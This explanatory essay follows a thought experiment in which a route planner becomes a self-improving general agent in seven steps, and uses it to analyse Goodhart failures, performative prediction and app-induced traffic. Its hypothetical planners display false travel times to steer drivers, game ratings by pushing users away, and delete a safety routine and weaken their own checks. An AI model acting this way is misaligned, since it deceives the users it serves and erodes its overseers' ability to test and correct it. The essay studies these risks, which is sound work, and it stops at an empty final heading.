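# When a narrow AI system is made general step by step: where Goodhart failures become catastrophic

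## The question about Google Maps and the terms it needs

In 2012 a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, asked readers to suppose that programmers gradually turned Google Maps into a "seed AI", an AI that can improve itself. The commenter then asked, "at what point would it become an existential risk and how?" An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

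The question concerns a well-known problem in AI safety. Any program that searches for a best answer needs a number to rank the answers by, and that number is only a stand-in for what people want. In a navigation app, the difference between the two might delay a driver by ten minutes. It is much less clear how much harm it would do in a program that could do many things besides planning routes. It is also unclear whether the harm would increase steadily as programmers extended the program, or jump at one particular change.

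### Where the question came from

The commenter was almost certainly Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu. In another discussion from the same months, Kruel asked nearly the same question about Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and took the lack of an answer as a sign that the danger was imaginary. From 2011 to 2013, Kruel published a series of interviews asking people what they thought of AI and its possible risks (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*).

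Google Maps was on people's minds because of a post that appeared on the forum on 11 May 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute held that a machine far more intelligent than humans would probably destroy humanity unless its builders took great care over its goals. One of Karnofsky's objections was that the Institute had neglected the difference between an "agent" and a "tool", and his example of a tool was Google Maps. As Karnofsky understood it, the program compares several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the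 program has no reason to trick anyone.

The same post expressed the difference as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given fixed data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent program could too, which would make it much safer. LessWrong's entry on *Tool AI* credits him with the term. People have disputed ever since whether the distinction would hold in a powerful system.

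Kruel raised the question in a thread about another objection in that post, that the Institute's fears depended on a "discrete jump" from specialised programs to a general one, and that nobody had publicly argued for such a jump. Kruel's thought experiment removes the jump. If programmers can get from Google Maps to a seed AI by small changes, someone who expects a disaster ought to be able to say roughly where along the way it happens. The replies were short. One commenter placed the danger at self-improvement. Another placed it at the point where a general system, trying to return better search results, worked out that modifying itself would speed up the search. A third pointed to the Street View cars, which already gave the program a kind of arms, and a fourth doubted that computer programs form a series that anyone can move along gradually.

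Self-improving software was hypothetical then. Karnofsky remarked that the idea sounded powerful but had not led to many "explosions" so far. By August 2026, leading AI developers were saying that machines were beginning to accelerate their own evolution, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Nobody reached that point by extending a route planner, so the Google Maps series remains a thought experiment. It is useful because it starts with a program simple enough for anyone to see exactly what it does.

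### What a route planner computes

A month after the post appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, answered it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). The reply includes a sketch of how a programmer might build a route planner. The program represents the road network as a graph, in which points are junctions and lines are the stretches of road between them. Each line has a weight, such as the expected number of minutes it takes to drive. The task is to find the path from start to destination with the lowest total weight.

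Checking every path is out of the question, because the number of paths multiplies at each junction. A standard way round this is an algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star"). The program keeps a list of partial routes and gives each one a score,

f = g + h

where g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. A simple choice for h is the straight-line distance to the destination, driven at the highest legal speed. At every turn the program extends whichever partial route has the lowest f. It stops when a complete route reaches the top of the list. So long as h never overstates the remaining cost, that route is the cheapest one in the graph.

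Suppose a driver can reach the station through junction A, four minutes from home, or junction B, three minutes from home. The program estimates that the rest of the trip takes at least four minutes from A and at least seven from B. Junction A scores 4 + 4 = 8 and B scores 3 + 7 = 10, so the program extends the route through A, even though B is nearer to home. The map gives five minutes for the road from A to the station, so the complete route takes nine. No route through B can take less than ten, so the program stops without examining the roads beyond B.

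Even this can be too slow on a large network. Yudkowsky mentions a variant called weighted A*, which multiplies h by a factor above one. With a factor of 1.5, the search heads more directly for the destination and examines fewer junctions, but the route it returns may have a cost up to 1.5 times the lowest possible. The details of the algorithm, as well as the costs, then determine which of the nearly-best routes it returns.

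The procedure finds a path with a low total through a set of numbers, without considering what the driver wants. Those numbers may or may not describe the road or the driver's needs. The true objective is what the designers or users want. Somebody driving to a hospital appointment wants to arrive safely and on time, without too much confusion on the way, and probably wants to avoid driving through a playground. The proxy is the measurable stand-in for the true objective that the system uses as its score, here the predicted minutes.

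Optimisation pressure means how hard a system searches for high proxy scores. A program that compares a million routes exerts far more of it than one that compares three. Faster hardware, a cleverer algorithm or longer training can all increase it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that chooses its advice by how happy the user would be afterwards, which would exert pressure towards convincing the user to take drugs. Drugs would produce a high score, so a hard enough search is likely to find them even though no programmer would have written them into the score.

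A narrow system is built for one kind of task and has a fixed set of possible outputs. A route planner is one example, since it can only output a path through the map, whatever a user types in. A general agent takes on many kinds of task, makes its own plans and carries them out.

In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Karnofsky sketched something in between, a "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in a few lines of pseudocode. The program works out from the user's request what the user values. It then goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, keeps the best action found so far, and reports the winner. The pseudocode describes a route planner that searches over actions instead of routes. Yudkowsky replied that no computer could run through all possible actions, any more than Google Maps runs through all possible routes,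 so the answer would again depend partly on which actions the search could easily generate. He also listed four components whose workings nobody had explained: the grasp of what the user wants, the model of the world, the planning method and the explanation to the user. In a real route planner, each of these is trivial or nearly so. The user types in the destination, the model of the world is a road map with travel times, A* does the planning, and the explanation is a coloured line on a screen.

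### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

What goes wrong with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people rely on it for control. People have since applied the phrase to many different situations. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them, building on an earlier list by Scott Garrabrant. In the paper, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. A Goodhart failure is a loss on the true objective caused by optimising the proxy.

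Their formal setting has a set S of possible states of the world. Each state s has a true value G(s), which nobody can measure directly, and a measurable proxy value M(s). The optimiser picks a threshold c and permits only states where M(s) is at least c, so raising c means selecting harder on the proxy. For a route planner, each state is a way the journey might go, M could be the predicted minutes saved, and G is how well the journey serves the driver.

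Regressional failure comes from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the true value plus a random error, M = G + error, so choosing the highest M partly means choosing the most favorable error. Suppose twenty routes all take 30 minutes, and the planner's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The lowest of the twenty estimates will be about 26 minutes on average. With a thousand such routes, the lowest will average between 23 and 24. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure. It is also fairly benign in this simple form, because when routes do differ, a high-scoring one still tends to be better than average, though not as good as it looks.

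Extremal failure happens when selection pushes the system into unusual conditions, where the relation between proxy and true value no longer holds. One of its two causes is that the proxy's builders fitted too simple a model. For example, the programmers of a route planner with a fuel-saving option might fit a straight line to data from roads where cars travel at 80 to 120 kilometres an hour. In that range, slower driving uses less fuel. The line keeps falling below 80, so a planner that minimises predicted consumption will pick back lanes at 20 kilometres an hour with a stop sign on every corner, where a petrol engine burns more per kilometre than it does on the motorway.

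Extremal failure can also come from a change of regime, where the proxy was right over the whole observed range but a different process takes over outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with a true value that equals the proxy plus one constant up to some boundary a, and the proxy plus a different constant beyond it. They mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than the instrument can tolerate. For a route planner, the boundary might be an empty road. Fewer phones moving along a road ordinarily means a quicker drive, but a road with no phones may be under water.

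In causal failure, the optimiser's own action breaks the relation between the metric and the goal. A planner notices that a side street is quick and sends four thousand drivers down it, which makes it slow. The planner need not have been wrong, since the street was quick until the advice went out. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several forms of causal failure by where in the causal chain the intervention falls. The bluntest is to set the metric directly, as when a teacher improves a class's results by changing the grades. A planner with permission to edit its own log of arrival times could likewise shorten every recorded journey without any car going faster. Ordinary planners have no such permission, but it is easy to imagine programmers granting it for some good reason.

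Adversarial failure requires other agents, such as people, with their own goals. For example, residents who are tired of traffic report crashes that never happened, so the planner lowers their street's score and drivers take a longer route. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" in this category. In a story they treat with some caution, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. Here the regulator creates the problem by rewarding others for a high score. The developers of an AI system can be in the same position if they train it to earn a score and it is capable enough to find a way to raise the score that defeats its purpose.

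### Why extremal failure matters most here

All four kinds can get worse as a system becomes more capable. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power is directed at the proxy, and that this is why AI makes them especially critical. Extremal failure is especially relevant to Kruel's question, though, because making a narrow system general means deliberately taking it out of the conditions in which anyone checked its proxy.

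A system can leave those conditions in two ways, which are easy to confuse. It can search harder among the same options, which corresponds to raising the threshold c, or its developers can give it new options, which enlarges the set S. The four-kinds paper mostly considers the effect of selection on a fixed set. A planner that searches the streets of Leeds a million times harder may well find strange routes, but it can only return routes through Leeds. If it can also send messages and control traffic lights, the new states include one where every light on the user's route stays green while everyone else waits at red, including an ambulance on a cross street. That state scores very well when the measure is the user's travel time.

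The proxy in that example has not changed. Minutes saved was a good proxy for a good journey while the planner could only choose roads, because nearly every way of saving a driver time by choosing roads is harmless. The limits on the planner's outputs helped specify what people wanted, and probably nobody had written that down because nobody needed to.

Extremal failure is also hard to predict. In the regime-change model, two different rules give the same result in every case below the boundary a, so no amount of data from below the boundary can distinguish them. A developer can test the old planner on ten million ordinary journeys and learn nothing about which plans the same score will rank highest once the system controls the lights. Data from ordinary use do help with regressional failure, because they show the size of the errors and an engineer can correct for it.

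The kinds of Goodhart failure often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, and the same mistaken belief can produce an extremal failure when a system selects among existing states and a causal one when it intervenes. The traffic-light case is partly causal, since the system changes the traffic instead of picking a way through it. The emphasis on extremal failure is therefore a guide to where a developer should look first, and doesn't rule out the other kinds. An extremal failure can also be trivial. The planner that crawls along back lanes to save fuel has failed in this way, but wastes only a few litres of petrol.

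### Catastrophic failure, and two separate questions

Extremal failures can be as minor as wasted petrol, so "catastrophic" needs a definition. A failure is catastrophic only if the harm is very large, spreads beyond the task, and cannot be undone by correcting the system afterwards. The jammed side street meets none of these conditions. If a planner sends a driver onto a flooded road and the driver drowns, the loss is terrible and irreversible, but it is limited to one journey, and the operators can mark the road as shut within the hour. This is a fatal accident, but not a catastrophe in the sense used here. Existential risks are at the most severe end of the range.

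The condition about correction matters because route planners became good through correction after the fact. Drivers complain, engineers fix the map, and the next driver has a better journey. A failure is catastrophic if this kind of correction can no longer help after it. Karnofsky wrote that complex plans usually fail when they lack feedback loops, and he was thinking of a plan to switch on an all-powerful machine with no chance to experiment first.

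Kruel asked at what point the danger would appear and how, and the two questions can have different answers. The "how" concerns the failure mode, which is the way a system fails. The failure mode and the amount of harm can each change without the other. Suppose, in the flooded road example, that two hundred thousand cars are following the same planner during an evacuation. The failure mode is the same, since the program still treats a closed road as a quiet one and a corrected map would fix it, but the harm could be thousands of times greater.

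In the opposite case, the harm is small. A planner whose score depends on users accepting its first suggestion might come to display slightly inflated times for all the alternatives. Each driver loses perhaps a minute. Yet this planner fails in a way that none of the earlier examples did, and correcting the map would not fix it, because the planner now uses the display to raise its score, not just to show the result of its search. Yudkowsky passes on a commenter's example of what the same failure mode could do in a more general system. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers, with a claimed reliability of 99.999 per cent, that death is certain and near. As the system had predicted, the patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

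A tipping point is a small change in the system after which its failure mode or the harm it does changes sharply. Only one of the two could have a tipping point, or each could have one at a different place in the series. If the failure mode changes while the harm is still a lost minute, developers who are watching for the change have a chance to catch it in a test. If the harm increases sharply while the failure mode stays the same, the cause may be only that more people have come to rely on the system, and developers might see nothing new when they test the program by itself.

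## Turning a route planner into a general agent in seven steps

To answer Kruel's question clearly, we have to specify the small changes. In this example, step 0 is a planner that finds the shortest path on a fixed map, and seven changes turn it into a general agent that can improve its own code. The series is an illustration. Another writer could divide it into more or fewer steps, and developers could take the steps in a different order. Using one fixed series lets readers trace each new kind of failure to the change that made it possible.

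Each step keeps what the earlier ones added. The steps differ in what the system can affect, what it models, what earns it a high score, who checks its output, and how far ahead it counts the consequences of its choices (its horizon).

### Steps 0 and 1: from a fixed map to live traffic

At step 0 the planner models only the roads, using a map with a fixed number of minutes for each stretch. Its score is the total minutes for one trip, and its horizon ends with that trip. It can only change the route shown on one driver's screen, which the driver checks before setting off and again against the road while driving.

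The Goodhart failures at this step come from preferences that travel time doesn't capture. The artificial intelligence textbook on artint.info notes that map applications ask where the user wants to go, and sometimes whether to avoid tolls or highways, but don't usually ask what the user wants to minimize. Its examples include someone who may want a scenic route or one that avoids a relative's home, and people can't always put such preferences into words. The driver's ability to ignore the advice limits the harm to one poor journey, but drivers don't always use this safeguard. They have followed directions into danger often enough for the phrase "death by GPS" to catch on.

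Step 1 replaces the fixed minutes with travel times that the planner learns from live data. Navigation apps work out traffic speed from the locations of people's phones, according to the Bay Area radio station KALW (2017). Google Maps now takes in more than five million traffic updates every second, according to *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026). The score and the horizon stay the same. Live data correct many small errors but introduce the assumption that a road with little traffic is a good one to take.

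In December 2017 that assumption may have sent people towards a wildfire. The Skirball Fire had closed Interstate 405, a main freeway in Los Angeles. Officials said that apps had directed some drivers into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders, as KPCC reported in *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). In *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017), a USA Today reporter described asking Waze, a Google-owned navigation app, for another route to the Getty Center museum. Waze suggested back streets through Bel Air, but a police officer was stopping cars at a junction on the way because the road led to the fire. Another driver complained on Twitter that Waze had suggested driving right through the fire to save eight minutes.

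USA Today's explanation was that Waze sends drivers to quieter streets when it detects gridlock, even if those streets are quiet because everyone has fled. KPCC offered this only as a possibility, and added that nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. If the explanation is right, this was an extremal failure of the change-of-regime kind, like the flooded road that looks quick because no phones are moving along it.

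Waze corrected its map, but slowly. Information about closed roads passed from officers in the field through several checks before it reached Waze. A Waze spokeswoman told Carrier Management (2017) that the fires were moving so fast that the app had trouble keeping up. By Thursday, the day after the first complaints, Waze showed between 110 and 150 closed stretches of road, depending on the report. None of the three reports mentions an injured driver. Police officers and what drivers could see for themselves limited the harm while the map was wrong.

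### Step 2: enough followers to change the traffic

Step 2 needs no new code. The planner becomes popular, and so many drivers follow its advice that the advice alters the traffic.

Suppose 4,000 cars travel from a suburb to a city every morning. They can use a highway, which takes 20 + n/100 minutes when n cars are on it, or a side road, which always takes 40. If only 40 drivers follow the planner and the rest keep to the side road out of habit, the planner sends its 40 users to the highway and they arrive in 20.4 minutes, saving almost 20 minutes each. If all 4,000 follow the same advice, the highway takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes, and everyone would have been faster on the side road.

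Drivers who choose for themselves do better than that. They keep moving to the highway as long as it is quicker, and stop when

20 + n/100 = 40,

which gives n = 2,000. Every driver then takes 40 minutes. Researchers commonly model app users in this way, as people who each minimise their own travel time, according to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023). They call it selfish routing. In this example it wastes the highway entirely, since all 4,000 drivers would also take 40 minutes if the highway did not exist.

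The best split puts fewer cars on the highway. The total time for all drivers is

T(n) = n(20 + n/100) + 40(4,000 − n) = 160,000 − 20n + n²/100,

which is lowest at n = 1,000. The highway then takes 30 minutes and the side road 40, for an average of 37.5. One more car on the highway would spend 30 minutes there and delay each of the 1,000 others by a hundredth of a minute, which comes to 10 minutes. The full cost of that car is 40 minutes, the same as on the side road. Beyond this point each driver who switches to the highway saves less time than the others lose.

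With the same numbers, a planner's good advice becomes bad as more drivers follow it. If f drivers follow a planner that always recommends the highway and the others stay on the side road, the average journey takes 40 − f/200 + f²/400,000 minutes. It falls to 37.5 minutes at 1,000 followers, climbs back to 40 at 2,000 and reaches 60 at 4,000. The planner itself doesn't change as it gains followers, so testing it alone would give the same result at every point.

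*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. The simulations combined GPS data, road networks and the recommendations of leading navigation providers. As more simulated drivers followed the advice, traffic gathered on fewer roads, and at full adoption route diversity had fallen by up to 14 per cent. The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but past a threshold that depended on the city and the service, the reduction shrank, disappeared or became an increase.

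Other evidence is more favourable to the apps. The journal version of *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* cites a Google Maps simulation in Salt Lake City in which Google's routing cut average travel time by 6.5 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 per cent. It also describes research on the apps' effects as fragmented and contradictory. A result from one city, with one service at one level of use, probably can't settle whether the apps help overall.

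### Streets that paid for other people's minutes

Average travel time also leaves out everyone who isn't driving. *Integration of Information Patterns* (2017) models what happens as a growing share of motorists use a routing app. The app moves traffic off the freeway, so travel times on the freeway and the smaller roads converge, at 40 minutes in the example. This may look like a success to drivers, but people who live on the smaller roads get a queue outside their homes.

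Hall Lane, in Newtown, Connecticut, is a country road about one and a half lanes wide. It normally carries 125 to 150 vehicles a day, according to the town's police chief in *You Can Get There From Here* (Communications of the ACM). Whenever an accident blocked the nearby interstate, navigation apps sent about 600 drivers down the lane, including coaches and lorries with long trailers. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck and needed towing, which made the delays worse. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, 2018) reports that Los Angeles residents blamed apps for a string of crashes on Baxter Street, one of the city's steepest. The evidence in such cases is mostly testimony from residents and local officials, and traffic was also growing for other reasons. But Newtown's numbers are hard to explain without the apps, since the extra vehicles appeared when the interstate was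 blocked.

The diversions don't always help the drivers either. Alexandre Bayen, a transport researcher at Berkeley, showed a simulation of a freeway after an accident, with no drivers using routing apps and with 20 per cent using them. With the apps, queues built up at the off-ramps and added to the traffic on the freeway (Route Fifty, *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*, 2018).

No single driver can check for this kind of failure, because each sees only a quicker route. That leaves the checking to towns, which have few ways to correct the planner itself and so restrict or alter their streets instead. Leonia, a New Jersey borough of about 9,200 people near the George Washington Bridge, barred non-residents from some 60 side streets at commuting times, with fines of $200, as the Associated Press reported in *Town beset by traffic via navigation apps closes off streets*. A court struck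 the rules down in August 2018 because the borough had not got state approval, and the borough passed revised ones in September, according to the judge's opinion (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). Newtown made Hall Lane one-way. Berkeley put giant flowerpots in junctions, which slowed the traffic, and the apps stopped recommending those streets because the data showed they were slow. Jane Macfarlane, who directs a research centre on smart cities at the University of California, Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM that she knew of no change to the routing systems themselves.

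### When a prediction changes what it predicts

A body of theory covers systems like the planner at step 2. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence the outcome they predict, and it lists traffic forecasts among its examples. The basic object is a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that will appear once people use a model with settings θ. A developer who fits the model to old data and then releases it will see different data, partly because of the release.

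Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, distinguish two things a developer might aim for. Write Risk(θ, D(θ′)) for the average loss of settings θ on the data that settings θ′ produce. A stable point is a θ that does at least as well as any other on the data it produces itself:

θ_stable = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_stable)).

An optimal point is the θ with the lowest risk when each candidate faces its own data:

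θ_optimal = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ)).

In the highway example, let θ be the number of cars the planner sends to the highway, and let the loss be the average journey time. The stable point is θ = 2,000, where both roads take 40 minutes and the planner has no reason in the data to change its advice. The optimal point is θ = 1,000, but it isn't stable. The data there show that the highway takes 30 minutes and the side road takes 40, so a planner that treats those times as fixed would send everyone to the highway.

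Refitting the model to fresh data may not help. Suppose the planner refits each morning to the previous day's data. On Monday it sends everyone to the highway, and the trip takes 60 minutes. On Tuesday it sends everyone to the side road, which leaves the highway empty, so on Wednesday it sends them all back. The average over the week is about 50 minutes. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that repeated refitting always reaches a stable point when the loss and the distribution map are mathematically well-behaved, but an all-or-nothing planner doesn't meet that condition.

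Stable points are also much easier to confirm than optimal ones. A developer can confirm a stable point using only the data that one model has produced, but confirming an optimal point requires comparing every possible model on the data each would produce. A planner may therefore look perfect in its own records even though a better one exists. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) illustrates this with another toy traffic model, in which a routing system appears to be the best available because it has shaped the traffic its developers use to evaluate it.

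Kehrenberg and colleagues separate performative prediction from Goodhart's law, which they connect with deliberate manipulation of a measure. Nobody manipulates anything when a recommended road fills up. In Manheim and Garrabrant's broader sense, the full road is still a causal Goodhart failure. The disagreement is mostly about words, but the distinction is useful at the next two steps, where a planner can start to exploit its influence.

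### Step 3: predicting what drivers will do

At step 2 the planner affects traffic without modelling its own effect. At step 3 it predicts how drivers will respond to its advice before giving it, and adds up the travel minutes of everyone it advises. Engineers would have a strong reason to make this change, since it prevents the 60-minute highway. The planner's horizon is still a single journey.

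The planner can now influence drivers through what it shows on the screen. To reach the best split, it has to get 3,000 drivers to accept a 40-minute road while the highway takes 30. It could give different people different routes, but artint.info's textbook warns that this may make users suspicious. The textbook suggests guaranteeing that nobody can do better by ignoring the advice, which requires all the recommended routes to take equally long. In the example, that guarantee returns everyone to a 40-minute trip.

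The planner could also lower the average by showing 3,000 of the drivers a false highway time of 41 minutes. They would take the side road, the other 1,000 would drive the highway quickly, and the average would be 37.5 minutes. Compared with honest figures, this saves 10,000 minutes every morning, or about 167 hours, and no driver arrives any later. A search over possible displays would rank it first, unless the score also counts accuracy. Drivers might not agree to it, though, because they use a map partly to find out what is true.

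Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, call the two mechanisms learning, where a system fits its predictions to the world, and steering, where it changes the world so that its loss falls. They use "performative power" to mean how much a platform can steer people through its predictions. A planner with 40 users has almost none, however well it models them, so the harm from step 3 depends heavily on step 2. At this stage, people can still limit the harm by comparing the displayed times with recorded ones or by using a second app.

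### Step 4: ratings over several weeks

Minutes are a crude measure of a good journey, so at step 4 the developers instead score the planner on users' ratings, or on how much people use it, over several weeks. This looks like an improvement because a rating can reflect confusing junctions, ugly roads and arriving flustered, which travel time doesn't measure. The planner now models users' satisfaction and habits as well as their driving. Its planning horizon also grows from one trip to about a month, which affects the value of a choice.

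A planner could raise the new score without improving journeys. It could pad its estimated arrival times so that drivers feel they have arrived early. If the score measures usage, the planner could vary the route to work from day to day so that drivers never learn the way and keep using the app. If the score is an average rating, the planner could raise it by losing the users who are hard to please. Suppose 800 users give an average of 4.6 stars and 200 users in a badly congested district give an average of 3.0, for an overall average of 4.28. If poor advice drives the 200 away, the average rises to 4.6.

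Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied that last possibility in learning systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who visits and what they like so that their clicks are easier to predict.

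"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner does it. At step 3, the planner's average journey time would improve if people in the congested district left. But the system counts only the current trip, so training doesn't link bad advice today to a better average next month, and the incentive stays hidden. Lengthening the time horizon can reveal it.

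Krueger and colleagues tested for this with tiny artificial problems they called unit tests. In one, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round's reward, so it was meant to defect every time. If it cooperated, it would be giving up reward now to improve its future situation, which is the kind of influence they wanted to keep hidden.

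The ordinary versions passed. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated even though each still counted only the current round, because the outer loop selected for longer-term benefit. Q-learning, another common method, failed in some runs without any outer loop, cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five experiments.

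In a toy model of a news site, the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further than under ordinary training. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which the researchers took to mean that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. They had deliberately built the possibility of a shift into the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how common such shifts are on real websites. They also varied the training method but not the recommender's scope, which was limited to recommending articles throughout.

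For the route planner, the outer loop is the worrying part. A company that runs ten versions of its app for a month, then keeps and copies the best-rated one, is doing something like population-based training. It could reach step 4 without anyone deciding to give the planner a longer horizon. Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they called context swapping, which rotates learners between copies of the environment so that they don't benefit from their own influence. A map company might do this by moving versions between cities. Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in the unit tests, but it didn't work in the news model.

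At step 4, the output is checked mostly by product managers looking at averages, which may themselves be misleading. Users can still leave, and an auditor can compare ratings with recorded journeys, but both safeguards weaken if the planner has become hard to do without.

### Steps 5 to 7: acting, taking any request and rewriting itself

Before step 5, a person has to do the driving. At step 5 the system acts for itself: it books, pays, drives the car or sets traffic signals, and it has to model the effects of those actions. The score and the horizon can stay as they were at step 4, but the set of possible outputs is far larger, including green lights that hold up an ambulance.

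Milder failures are easier to overlook. People dislike hunting for a parking space, so a system scored on user ratings might reserve a space in three different car parks and cancel two on arrival. Each user would be delighted. But if the system did this for all 4,000 drivers, it would hold up to 12,000 spaces, and other drivers would struggle to park. Users check the output only if the system asks them to confirm, and they have little reason to object to a free reservation. The main limits on the harm are permissions: a spending cap, a ban on duplicate bookings, and a period in which someone can cancel. Cancelling works because a booking can be undone without lasting damage, whereas driving through a junction can't be undone.

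Step 6 removes the restriction to travel. The system takes any request and composes its own plan, so it is no longer narrow in the sense defined earlier. It has to model whatever the task involves, its horizon is as long as the task, and it can affect anything its accounts and tools reach. In earlier steps the developers chose the score and tested it on many journeys, but now the system has to work out from each request what would count as success.

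Suppose a user types, "Make sure I'm never late for work again." The agent could tell the user to leave home earlier, book a taxi every morning, message the user's employer to ask for a later start, or cancel the children's dentist appointment on Tuesday. All of these plans may score well on punctuality, but nobody has checked whether punctuality is a good measure of any of them, because that measure didn't exist until the user typed the request. The user probably sees the outcome and perhaps a summary, but not every message the agent sends. Developers can limit the harm with budgets, time limits and narrow access to accounts, though each limit also makes the system less useful as a general agent.

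At step 7 the system improves its own code. It can now affect its own search, score and possibly the checks on its behaviour, and it has to model its own workings. Its horizon extends across versions, since each change shapes the system that makes the next. Suppose it tests each new version on 10,000 recorded journeys, none of which took place during a fire. A routine that looks up emergency road closures slows every search and never improves a result in the test. The system deletes it, and the new version scores higher. Engineers who read the change might notice the problem, but they probably won't if they approve hundreds of changes a day on the strength of the test. Human approval, tests the system cannot edit and the ability to restore an old version all limit the harm, provided the system hasn't already weakened them.

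The table lists the features of each step. An entry such as "as before" means that the step leaves that feature alone.

| Step | What it can affect | What it models | Score | Horizon | Who checks the output | New Goodhart failure | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fixed map | One driver's route | Roads with set times | Minutes on one trip | One trip | The driver | Route is bad in ways that minutes leave out | Driver can ignore it |
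| 1. Live data | As before | Current speeds as well | As before | As before | Driver, map editors | Road looks fast because something is wrong there | Police, drivers' eyes, map corrections |
| 2. Mass use | Traffic across an area | As before, without its own effect | As before | As before | Towns; no single driver can | Advice fills the road it recommends; residents bear the cost | Road closures, one-way streets |
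| 3. Predicts responses | Drivers' beliefs and choices | Drivers as well as roads | Minutes, over all users | As before | Anyone comparing displayed and real times | False display produces better traffic | Audits, rival apps |
| 4. Ratings or usage | Users' habits, and who stays | Satisfaction over time | Ratings or usage | Weeks | Product managers, through averages | Padded times, dependence, driving users away | Users can leave; audits of real journeys |
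| 5. Acts | Money, bookings, cars, signals | Effects of its actions | As before | As before | User, if asked to confirm | Actions that serve users at others' expense | Permissions, spending caps, cancellation |
| 6. Any request | Whatever its tools reach | Whatever the task involves | Its own reading of the request | Length of the task | User, mostly after the event | Untested measure; means that nobody ruled out | Budgets, time limits, narrow access |
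| 7. Own code | Its search, score and checks | Its own workings | Tests of new versions | Across versions | Engineers, if they read the changes | Versions that beat the test or lose a safeguard | Protected tests, approval, old versions |

### How far Google Maps had gone by late 2026

Google Maps took steps 1 and 2 years ago. Steps 3 and 4 are harder to judge from outside. KPCC described the apps' routing algorithms as proprietary, and Google doesn't explain in its announcements whether the planner predicts drivers' responses or what measures its developers train it on. Macfarlane's remark suggests that routing has changed less than the rest of the product.

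In November 2025 Google announced that Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models, would make navigation in Google Maps more conversational. Google promised safeguards against Gemini sending drivers down the wrong road, according to the Associated Press report in Slashdot's *Gemini AI To Transform Google Maps Into a More Conversational Experience* (2025). By January 2026 a cyclist could have Gemini text a friend about running late, according to Google's *Gemini in navigation is now available for walking and cycling* (2026). In March, Google launched Ask Maps, which answers free-form questions about places and lets users book restaurant tables. Daniel's example is a user whose phone is dying and who wants to charge it without queuing for coffee.

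Part of step 5 followed in August. *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) explained that Ask Maps could find a restaurant along the user's route and put a dish in the online cart, leaving the user to review and complete the order. Ask Maps can also use information from a user's Gmail, such as a flight, but only if the user turns the connection on. In November, Google added multi-day itineraries and let Ask Maps book appointments for beauty treatments, pet care, and car and home repairs, online or by telephone (Steele, 2026, *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*). Appointment booking was available only in the United States at first.

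This is also part of step 6, since users can phrase requests as they like and Ask Maps carries out tasks with several stages. The tasks are still about places and travel. None of these announcements involves Maps driving a car, setting traffic signals or rewriting its own code.

Google also reached this point differently than Kruel imagined, by connecting the planner to a model that was already general. Ask Maps is therefore limited largely by what Google lets Gemini do inside Maps, and Google can lift one of these limits by connecting another service, without making the model more capable.

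## Which step might be the dangerous one

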